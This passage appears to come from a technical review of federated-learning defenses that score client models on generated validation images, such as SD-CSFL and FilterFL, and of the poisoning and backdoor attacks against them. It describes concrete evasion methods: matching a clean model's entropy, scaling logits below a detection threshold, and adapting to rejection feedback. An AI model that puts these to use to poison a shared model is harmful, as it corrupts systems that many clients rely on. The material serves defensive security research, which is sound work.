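Five bad images are enough in a set of 200, but it would take 300 in the set of 14,523 images that Alharbi and colleagues generated for CIFAR-10.

Which clients the server rejects depends on its threshold rule. Suppose seven clients are honest and three have the backdoor. Under the mean rule, the server starts rejecting typical honest clients when $f$ reaches the same 2.1 percent. A fixed cut-off of 0.75 admits the backdoored models even without any bad items, and rejects the honest ones only when $f$ passes 6.25 percent. A rule like FedFG's, which rejects clients scoring below half the average, would not reject honest clients until $f$ reached about 74 percent.

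Real scores also vary from client to client, so a tiny lead would not reverse every decision. The backdoored models would lead by 0.02, the same margin they trailed by at first, if $f$ were 4.1 percent.

The result depends heavily on the gap in clean accuracy. The ranking flips at 5 percent when the gap is 0.05 and at about 0.5 percent when it is 0.005. Some backdoors, like the one in the FLTrust digit experiments, don't reduce accuracy at all, so an attacker using one gets a good score without tampering with the generator.

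Honest models may also give the attacker's label by chance, which raises the share of poisoned validation examples needed to flip the ranking. On a two-class review task in Li and colleagues' pretraining study, models without a backdoor gave that label for 11 to 42 percent of triggered texts. At 42 percent, the share needed rises from 2.1 to 3.6 percent.

SD-CSFL ignores labels when it scores clients, so a false label alone cannot affect the scores. A trigger in the validation images still could, because a backdoored model probably makes very confident predictions on images that contain it, which lowers the model's average entropy. If honest models have an average entropy of 0.40 on all images, and a backdoored model averages 0.50 on clean images and 0.05 on triggered ones, about 22 percent of the images would need the trigger for the two averages to match.

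### The two attackers must share a trigger

The calculation assumes that whoever corrupted the generator and whoever controls the malicious clients use the same trigger and target class. If the bad items contain a small logo and the clients' backdoor responds to a white square, the backdoored models get those items wrong too. Both scores are then multiplied by $1-f$, and the honest models still score higher. The two attackers therefore have to cooperate or be the same person, even though the generator may have been trained long before the federation existed.

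The trigger and the false label must also appear in the same item, and neither image attack on web data produces that combination. In Jang and colleagues' attack, the logo appears on images that otherwise match their prompts. Suppose it appears on 45 percent of the validation images, spread evenly over ten classes, and a client's backdoor makes the model classify every image with the logo as "truck". The backdoored model is then wrong on nearly all the logo images that are not trucks. Its accuracy is about 0.49, compared with 0.80 for an honest model that ignores the logo, so the poison would expose the attacker's own client.

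The attacker does better if the logo appears only on trucks. But even with the logo on every truck in the set, the backdoored model scores 0.797, slightly below the honest model's 0.80, because honest models already recognize most trucks.

*Nightshade* produces the false label without a trigger, which suits a label-flipping client better. Suppose every image the server requests as a dog shows a cat, and a malicious client has trained its model to call cats dogs. On clean images, the honest model would score 0.80 and the malicious one 0.72, since it gets every cat wrong. On the poisoned set, the honest model gets the ten percent of items labeled "dog" wrong, while the malicious model gets most of them right. Both score 0.72, so the filter can no longer distinguish them.

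Li and colleagues did obtain triggers and false labels together, because their compromised language model wrote the image prompt and the label as a pair. A server can prevent this pairing by choosing the class word itself and asking the language model only for details such as color and background. SD-CSFL already works roughly this way.

### Ordinary errors and deliberate ones

Most errors in generated images are accidental. Web captions are often wrong, and some things appear online mainly in one setting. Khan and colleagues' generator, for example, drew bulls for "bullfrog." If 2 percent of the labels are wrong at random, the honest models in the earlier example score 0.784 and the backdoored ones 0.764, so the honest models still rank higher. Deliberate poison is more harmful at the same rate because all of it favors one answer.

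Some deliberate poison will have no connection to federated learning. Shan and colleagues propose *Nightshade* as a way for artists to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. A generator trained on images poisoned this way could give a server wrong pictures for its validation set.

An attacker could also exploit an error that the generator already makes. If the server uses a public generator, a malicious client can generate images with it, find a mistake it makes often, and train its own model to make the same mistake. This requires no access to the web data or the generator's weights, and no coordination between two attackers. It works only if the mistake is common enough and useful to the attacker, which will often not be the case. Keeping the choice of generator secret would make such a mistake harder to find.

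### Checking the generator

If a server pools equal numbers of images from three generators and only one generator is corrupt, about 6.2 percent of that generator's images must be bad before the ranking flips. It is better to score each client separately on each generator's images and use the median, because the attacker then has to corrupt two generators. But the generators may share training data. Two of the pretrained models in the *Nightshade* experiments were trained on LAION images, and poison made with one model also worked on others.

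A separate classifier can discard generated images that do not match the requested class. In the *Nightshade* tests, CLIP flagged nearly as many wrong images as people did and accepted more than 92 percent of images from clean generators. If the check removes 90 percent of bad items and no good ones, the attacker needs bad items to make up about 17 percent of the original set instead of 2.1 percent. The classifier should be trained on different data, since Carlini and colleagues showed that web data can also poison a CLIP model.

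A person who looks at 50 random images from a set with 2.1 percent bad items has a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one bad item. With 150 images, the chance is 96 percent. The inspector can spot a dog labeled "cat" without noticing that a tennis ball is the trigger. This makes mislabeled images easier to find than logos, which people in Jang and colleagues' study usually missed when they judged images one at a time. GPT-4o found the logos when it was given several images at once and asked what they had in common, so it makes sense to also inspect the images as a set.

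With twenty real photographs per class, the server could detect that a whole generated class is wrong, because most clients' models would recognize the real dogs but fail on the generated "dogs". It could not use the same photographs to confirm a ranking that depends on an accuracy difference of 0.02. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the server would need about 3,300 real images, assuming the two models make their mistakes independently. A server with that many real images would not need a generator.

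## Which attacks does generated validation data catch, and which does it miss?

A validation score depends only on a model's outputs on the validation images. Even with poor images, it can easily reveal an attack that damages most outputs, but it misses attacks that change outputs only on images the server never generates.

### Attacks that break ordinary predictions

The server can detect added noise and reversed updates even if its generated images aren't realistic, because these attacks lower the model's accuracy on nearly every kind of input. Noise destroys the fit between parameters that a trained network depends on, and a reversed update moves the parameters away from what honest clients have learned. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) observe in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that a large move in a random direction significantly lowers a model's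 accuracy.

Suppose the generated images are so poor that honest clients' models classify only 40 percent of them correctly, while a ruined model gets 10 percent right by chance. With 200 images, this 30-point gap is more than seven standard errors. This explains how Zafar and colleagues could detect nearly every crude attack with images that may have been unrecognizable.

The server can catch a wholesale label flip only if its labels match how honest models classify the images and it scores accuracy or loss instead of entropy. Smaller flips are harder to catch. If a poisoned model misclassifies half of the 4s and nothing else, its accuracy on ten balanced classes falls by 0.05. That is little more than two standard errors with 200 images, and the accuracies of honest clients with skewed data often differ by more.

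### Why clean images do not reveal a trigger

If a backdoored model and an honest one give the same outputs on every image without the trigger, they have the same accuracy, loss and entropy on any clean validation set. Real images have this limitation too, and generating more or better images does not remove it. *DeTrigger* (2024) says many existing defenses fail for the same reason, because a server that doesn't know the trigger can hardly distinguish malicious clients from honest ones.

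Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation*, measured how little a backdoor changes accuracy on clean images. Ten percent of clients were malicious, and the server used plain averaging. The attack success rate was between 93 and 99.8 percent on four image benchmarks. Compared with training without an attack, clean accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and rose by 0.1 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-100.

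A server would need about 28,000 images for a 0.6-point accuracy gap between two models to equal two standard errors, assuming the models make mistakes independently. Even then, it could not tell whether a backdoor or slightly worse training caused the gap. These figures are for the global model, but a single malicious client's model may lose more accuracy, especially if the client trains carelessly.

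Clean data can still help the server repair a model. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Flipping Weight Updates* (2024) uses the finding that a backdoor relies on neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. After training, the server runs an auxiliary data set through the global model, finds the input neurons with low activation and flips the associated weight updates. It raises the activation limit step by step until accuracy on the auxiliary data falls too far. A generated set could serve as the auxiliary data, but gaps in it would be harmful. For example, if it contained no owls, the neurons that respond to owls would look dormant, and the server might damage them without seeing any loss of accuracy. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) also removes backdoors from the model, using what CLIP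 has learned about images and text.

### Does a backdoor raise entropy on clean images?

SD-CSFL relies on a possible exception, that a backdoored model's predictions are less certain than an honest model's even on images without the trigger. This is plausible when the backdoored model cannot reliably detect the trigger. For example, a malicious client might have 100 pictures of cats, stamp a faint trigger on 50 of them and relabel those 50 "truck". If its model cannot detect the trigger at all, it does best by giving every cat picture a probability of 0.5 for each class, an entropy of 0.69. If it partly detects the trigger and gives clean cats a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "truck", the entropy is 0.33. Once it detects the trigger reliably, the entropy can fall to near zero for both kinds of picture.

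The extra entropy should therefore shrink as the network learns the trigger. Yang and colleagues build their defense on earlier findings that networks learn triggers faster than ordinary classes, so the conflict may not last long. The client in this example also gives up half of its clean pictures, and training on less clean data could also make its model less certain. The client can avoid this by stamping the trigger on copies and keeping the originals.

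An attacker who knows about the entropy score can remove what remains of the signal. It first trains a model honestly and records its average entropy, $H^*$, on clean images. It then trains the backdoored model, whose average entropy on the same images is $H$, with an added penalty:

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{trigger}}+\mu\,(H-H^*)^2$$

Rescaling the last layer has the same effect with less work and leaves the backdoor intact. Measuring entropy can therefore catch backdoors when the attacker doesn't account for it, as SD-CSFL's plots suggest, but a careful attacker can avoid detection with almost no extra effort.

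### FilterFL generates the trigger

A server could also try to generate the trigger itself. Yang and colleagues proposed this in their 2023 paper and revised it as *FilterFL* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, CCS 2025). The server uses no outside data. It compares the old global model with a provisional new one and looks for inputs that only the new one classifies confidently.

In the 2023 version, each round has three stages after the clients upload their models.

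1. The server averages all the uploads, including any poisoned ones, into a provisional model. A conditional generator then produces one image $x$ for each class $c$ by minimizing

$$L=\gamma\,\mathrm{std}\big(p_{\text{old}}(x)\big)+(1-\gamma)\big(1-p_{\text{new}}(c\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the standard deviation of the old model's class probabilities. It is zero when the old model assigns every class the same probability and about 0.3 when it assigns all the probability to one class out of ten. The second term falls as the provisional model assigns a higher probability to class $c$. The setting $\gamma$ controls the relative weight of the two terms. The resulting images contain what the model learned in this round, which may include a trigger.

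2. A second generator separates triggers from ordinary learning. For each class it produces a pattern, adds the pattern to the first-stage images of all the other classes and subtracts it from the image of its own class. Training rewards patterns that make the provisional model assign the other images to class $c$, and that make its confidence in class $c$ drop when the server subtracts them. The old model must remain unsure throughout.

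3. The server runs every client's model on these patterns. If a model assigns any pattern to the requested class with a confidence above a threshold $\rho$, the server rejects the client. It then averages the remaining models.

Suppose the attackers' target class is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.9. On the pattern for class 2, malicious models might be 99 percent confident and honest ones 30 percent. On the pattern for class 9, which nobody attacked, every model might be unsure. The server then rejects only the malicious clients, and it can accept every client in a round without an attack.

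The second stage relies on a trigger's ability to make the poisoned model assign other images to the target class, which ordinary content mostly lacks. When Yang and colleagues laid their generated trigger over other digits, the model assigned all of them to the target class. It did not clearly classify them all as 2s when the overlay was an ordinary 2.

FilterFL rejects a client whose model gives a generated image the requested label, which reverses the usual meaning of a validation score. Zafar and colleagues also train a conditional generator against the global model, but their server accepts such a client. Realistic images would be a disadvantage in FilterFL, because honest models would confidently label a perfectly drawn truck as a truck and the server would reject them. Zafar and colleagues' server can also train its generator while it waits for the clients, but FilterFL's has to wait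 for the uploads and then train two generators before the round can end.

### How well FilterFL worked

Yang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, of which the server selected ten per round. Malicious clients attacked whenever they were selected. The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 when 10 percent of clients were malicious, with accuracy in parentheses. Both are percentages.

| Defense | IID data | Alpha of 1 | Alpha of 0.5 | Alpha of 0.1 |
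|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no attack | 2.3 (87) | 2.1 (87) | 2.5 (86) | 6.5 (74) |
| None | 91.7 (84) | 88.9 (85) | 92.8 (85) | 97.0 (77) |
| Krum | 2.8 (85) | 3.3 (78) | 7.2 (71) | 3.7 (39) |
| FLAME | 10.9 (86) | 87.2 (84) | 93.8 (82) | 98.9 (67) |
| FilterFL | 2.3 (87) | 2.3 (87) | 2.5 (85) | 7.4 (73) |

With FilterFL, attack success rates are close to those for an unattacked model, which sometimes misclassifies a triggered image as the target class. On MNIST with 80 percent malicious clients, the attack success rate was 0.9 percent with FilterFL and at least 99.8 percent with each of the seven competing defenses. Accuracy fell from 98.4 to 93.8 percent, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the small number of honest clients left to learn from. FilterFL tolerates a malicious majority because it compares each model's confidence with a constant, and more attackers probably make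 the backdoor easier to generate.

The second stage is essential. On traffic signs with IID data, removing it lowered accuracy from 96 to 86 percent because the server rejected honest clients. At an alpha of 0.1, removing it raised the attack success rate from 0.5 to 90 percent. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the full method rejects honest clients, but its accuracy was close to the level without an attack, so wrong rejections probably did little damage.

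The FilterFL paper's claim that every competing defense performed catastrophically on the harder benchmarks is too strong. On traffic signs, Krum reached 94.3 percent accuracy with an attack success rate of 0.22, compared with 95.5 percent and 0.14 for FilterFL.

*Backdoor Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, a master's thesis (Zaid, 2026), reports that FilterFL becomes weak with skewed data and large numbers of attackers, the conditions under which it had looked best. Zaid also reports that running its two generators in every round takes a lot of computation. A version that runs them on a schedule and records each client's past behavior used about 80 percent less server computation and reduced the attack success rate by up to about 97 percent. The university has embargoed the full thesis until March 2027, so outside researchers cannot yet work out why the results differ.

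FilterFL also assumes that the old global model is clean. If a backdoor gets through once, the old model recognizes the trigger too, and comparing it with the new model no longer reveals the backdoor. An attacker could try to cause this by strengthening the backdoor so slowly that no single round shows a clear change. The attacker could also lower its model's confidence. Suppose a ten-class network gives a triggered image a logit of 6 for the target class and 0 for every other class, so its confidence is 0.98. Halving the logits lowers the confidence to 0.69, which is below a detection threshold of 0.9, and the model still predicts the target class. However, this also weakens the model's contribution to the average.

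FilterFL's assumption that one pattern per class works on all images may be another weakness. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed a backdoor attack, FTA, in which a generator makes a different, nearly invisible pattern for each image and gives the poisoned images internal features like those of the target class. They intended it to evade defenses that reconstruct a trigger, so it would be a good test for FilterFL. Yang and colleagues did not include it in their main experiments in 2023.

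### An attacker who builds a similar validation set

Suppose an attacker knows that the server generates images with Stable Diffusion and scores updates by their accuracy on them. The class names are usually public, because clients need them to train, and the prompts are easy to guess. The attacker generates 2,000 images of its own, trains a few models honestly to see what scores they get, and increases the damage in its poisoned model until the predicted score is still just high enough to pass.

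An attacker does not need the server's exact images to predict how a poisoned model will score on them. If the model correctly classifies 90 percent of images of the same kind and the server uses 200, the attacker can predict its score with a standard error of 0.022. Nearly all of that error comes from the server's small sample, so a larger validation set would make the score easier to predict.

Keeping the prompts secret makes the attacker's images less similar to the server's, but the prompts can't be very unusual because the server's images need to resemble the clients' data. Hiding which generator the server uses probably helps more.

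If the server reused the same 200 validation images every round, an attacker who obtained them could train a model to behave well on those images and badly elsewhere. Generating new images each round prevents this, but in most of these methods the images never leave the server anyway. New images also do not expose a backdoor. Suppose one generated image in 10,000 happens to contain something like the trigger. Over 200 rounds with 200 new images each, the chance that at least one such image appears is 98 percent, but a single image would lower a backdoored model's accuracy by only 0.005 in that round.

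An attacker can also learn from whether the server accepts its updates. In its standard form, SD-CSFL withholds the next global model from clients it rejects, so they can tell they were rejected. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called 3DFed, which determines whether the server has accepted its backdoored models and adapts them accordingly. Such an attacker could submit several versions and keep the strongest one that passes, without having to guess a prompt.

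Xie and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedFL, uses this kind of feedback to adapt without any knowledge of the defense. The attacker controls fake clients that have no real data. It chooses a random direction, up or down, for every parameter and pushes the same way in every round, so that small changes add up. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the global model has moved in those directions. If not, it infers that the server filtered out its updates and sends smaller ones. Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL breaks eight defenses, including FLTrust, whose trusted examples the attacker never sees.

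The paper does not test this attack against generated validation images. A relative threshold might well accept each small harmful update, but the damage to accuracy accumulates. A server could score the global model on a fixed generated set each round and stop training if the score keeps falling.

### Diffusion models on the attacker's side

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that generated data can help attackers. Some attacks imitate honest updates, which requires realistic data. Taking over many real devices to get that data is expensive. Mozaffari and colleagues instead assume that the attacker compromises one to five of 1,000 clients, trains a diffusion model on their images and gives the generated images to about 100 fake clients.

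The attacker computes the average update, $\theta_b$, that clients with such data would send. It then submits $\theta_b+\gamma\omega$, where $\omega$ is a harmful direction and $\gamma$ is the largest step that still gets past the server's aggregation rule. The table shows how many percentage points of CIFAR-10 accuracy the server lost when 10 percent of clients were malicious. The last column covers norm bounding, which caps the length of each update.

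| What the attacker has | Cost | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake clients, no data | $112 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 1.3 | 26.3 |
| 5 real clients, copies of their images | $500 | 11.0 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 5 real clients and a GAN | $500 | 41.3 | 54.7 | 43.5 | 29.5 |
| 5 real clients and a diffusion model | $500 | 42.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 | 34.1 |
| 100 real clients | $10,000 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 37.1 |

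With a diffusion model, data from five clients did nearly as much damage as data from 100, at a twentieth of the cost. The costs assume that a hijacked device costs one dollar and that one in 100 runs the target application. Copying the five clients' images did much less damage, and Mozaffari and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the resulting updates. The first row uses a simpler attack, so data alone does not explain its difference from the others.

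The attack did not require good generated images. An attacker with one compromised client had no examples of three of the ten classes and only one picture of an airplane, which the diffusion model reproduced with some randomness. The median rule still lost 42.5 points, as many as with five compromised clients, though Multi-Krum lost only 35.2.

Mozaffari and colleagues add that suitable public data could replace the stolen images. Images from a public generator might also work, and the more closely they resemble the clients' data, the more they help both the server and the attacker. But none of the four aggregation rules in the study uses validation data. A validation score might catch some of these attacks because they ruin accuracy on ordinary images, unless the attacker also uses its generated images to find the largest step that passes validation.

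Other attackers use generative models to make the poison. In *PCDM*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), malicious clients train a diffusion model on their own data and use it to make poisoned training examples, with a setting that balances damage against stealth. They compared seven attacks on five data sets against 11 defenses and report that theirs largely evades detection. They argue that GAN-generated poison is too uniform, while a diffusion model's randomness makes malicious updates look more like honest ones. Huang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Fabricated Flips*, propose an untargeted attack that needs no data.

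### How the direct studies compare

The table covers five methods published since PDGAN, which Zhao and colleagues tested on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes its behavior to get past the specific defense being tested.

| Method | Data sets | Clients | Malicious share | Attacks | Compared with | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGuard | Image classification | 100 | Up to 50% | Label flipping, sign flipping, noise, same value | Other aggregation strategies | None among these attacks |
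| Zafar and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 100, ten per round | 10–30% | Noise, label flipping, sign flipping, inner product | Rules without validation data, including the geometric median and MultiKrum | Left for future work |
| FedFG | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10–30% | Sign flipping, inner product, MPAF | Median, FoolsGold, DPR-PPFL, GAN-Filter and others | Left for future work |
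| SD-CSFL | CIFAR-10, 525 bird species | 30 | 20–60% | Inner product, ALIE, three backdoors | Ten defenses, none with a validation set | Attackers optimize triggers, but not against the entropy score |
| FilterFL (2023 version) | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs | 100, ten per round | 10–80% | Repeated backdoor attacks | Krum, MultiKrum, median, trimmed mean, RLR, added noise, FLAME | None in the main experiments |

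The results of these studies are not comparable because the studies use different attacks, networks and numbers of clients. FedGuard, Zafar and colleagues' method and FedFG were tested only against attacks that ruin accuracy, and FilterFL only against backdoors. FilterFL rejects only confident models, so it would probably accept one that noise has made unsure about everything. A server could run FilterFL alongside an accuracy filter, but honest clients would then have to pass both, and the studies in the table do not test the combination.

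The table includes only one comparison between two defenses that use generated data, FedFG against GAN-Filter. None of the five methods was compared with a small set of real images that costs as much to obtain as the generated data. SD-CSFL's test with real CIFAR-10 images comes closest, but it did not limit the real set to the number of images the server could have bought for the cost of generating the synthetic set.

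Real labeled examples may be cheap when they are ordinary photographs. If generating SD-CSFL's 14,523 images takes eight hours on a processor that costs $1 an hour, the server spends $8. At ten cents per labeled photograph, the same money buys 80 photographs, close to the 100 trusted examples that FLTrust used. If a labeled tissue image costs $5 of a pathologist's time, $8 buys only one, and generating images is much easier to justify, provided that the generator can produce images of tissue.

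A fair experiment would save every client's model from the same training run and score each one on both the 14,523 generated images and the 80 photographs, using the same threshold rule. Some attackers should have the server's generator, know the server's scoring rule, and learn whether the server accepted their last update. Reporting detection and honest-client rejection rates for each attack would show whether the generated images detect anything that the photographs miss.
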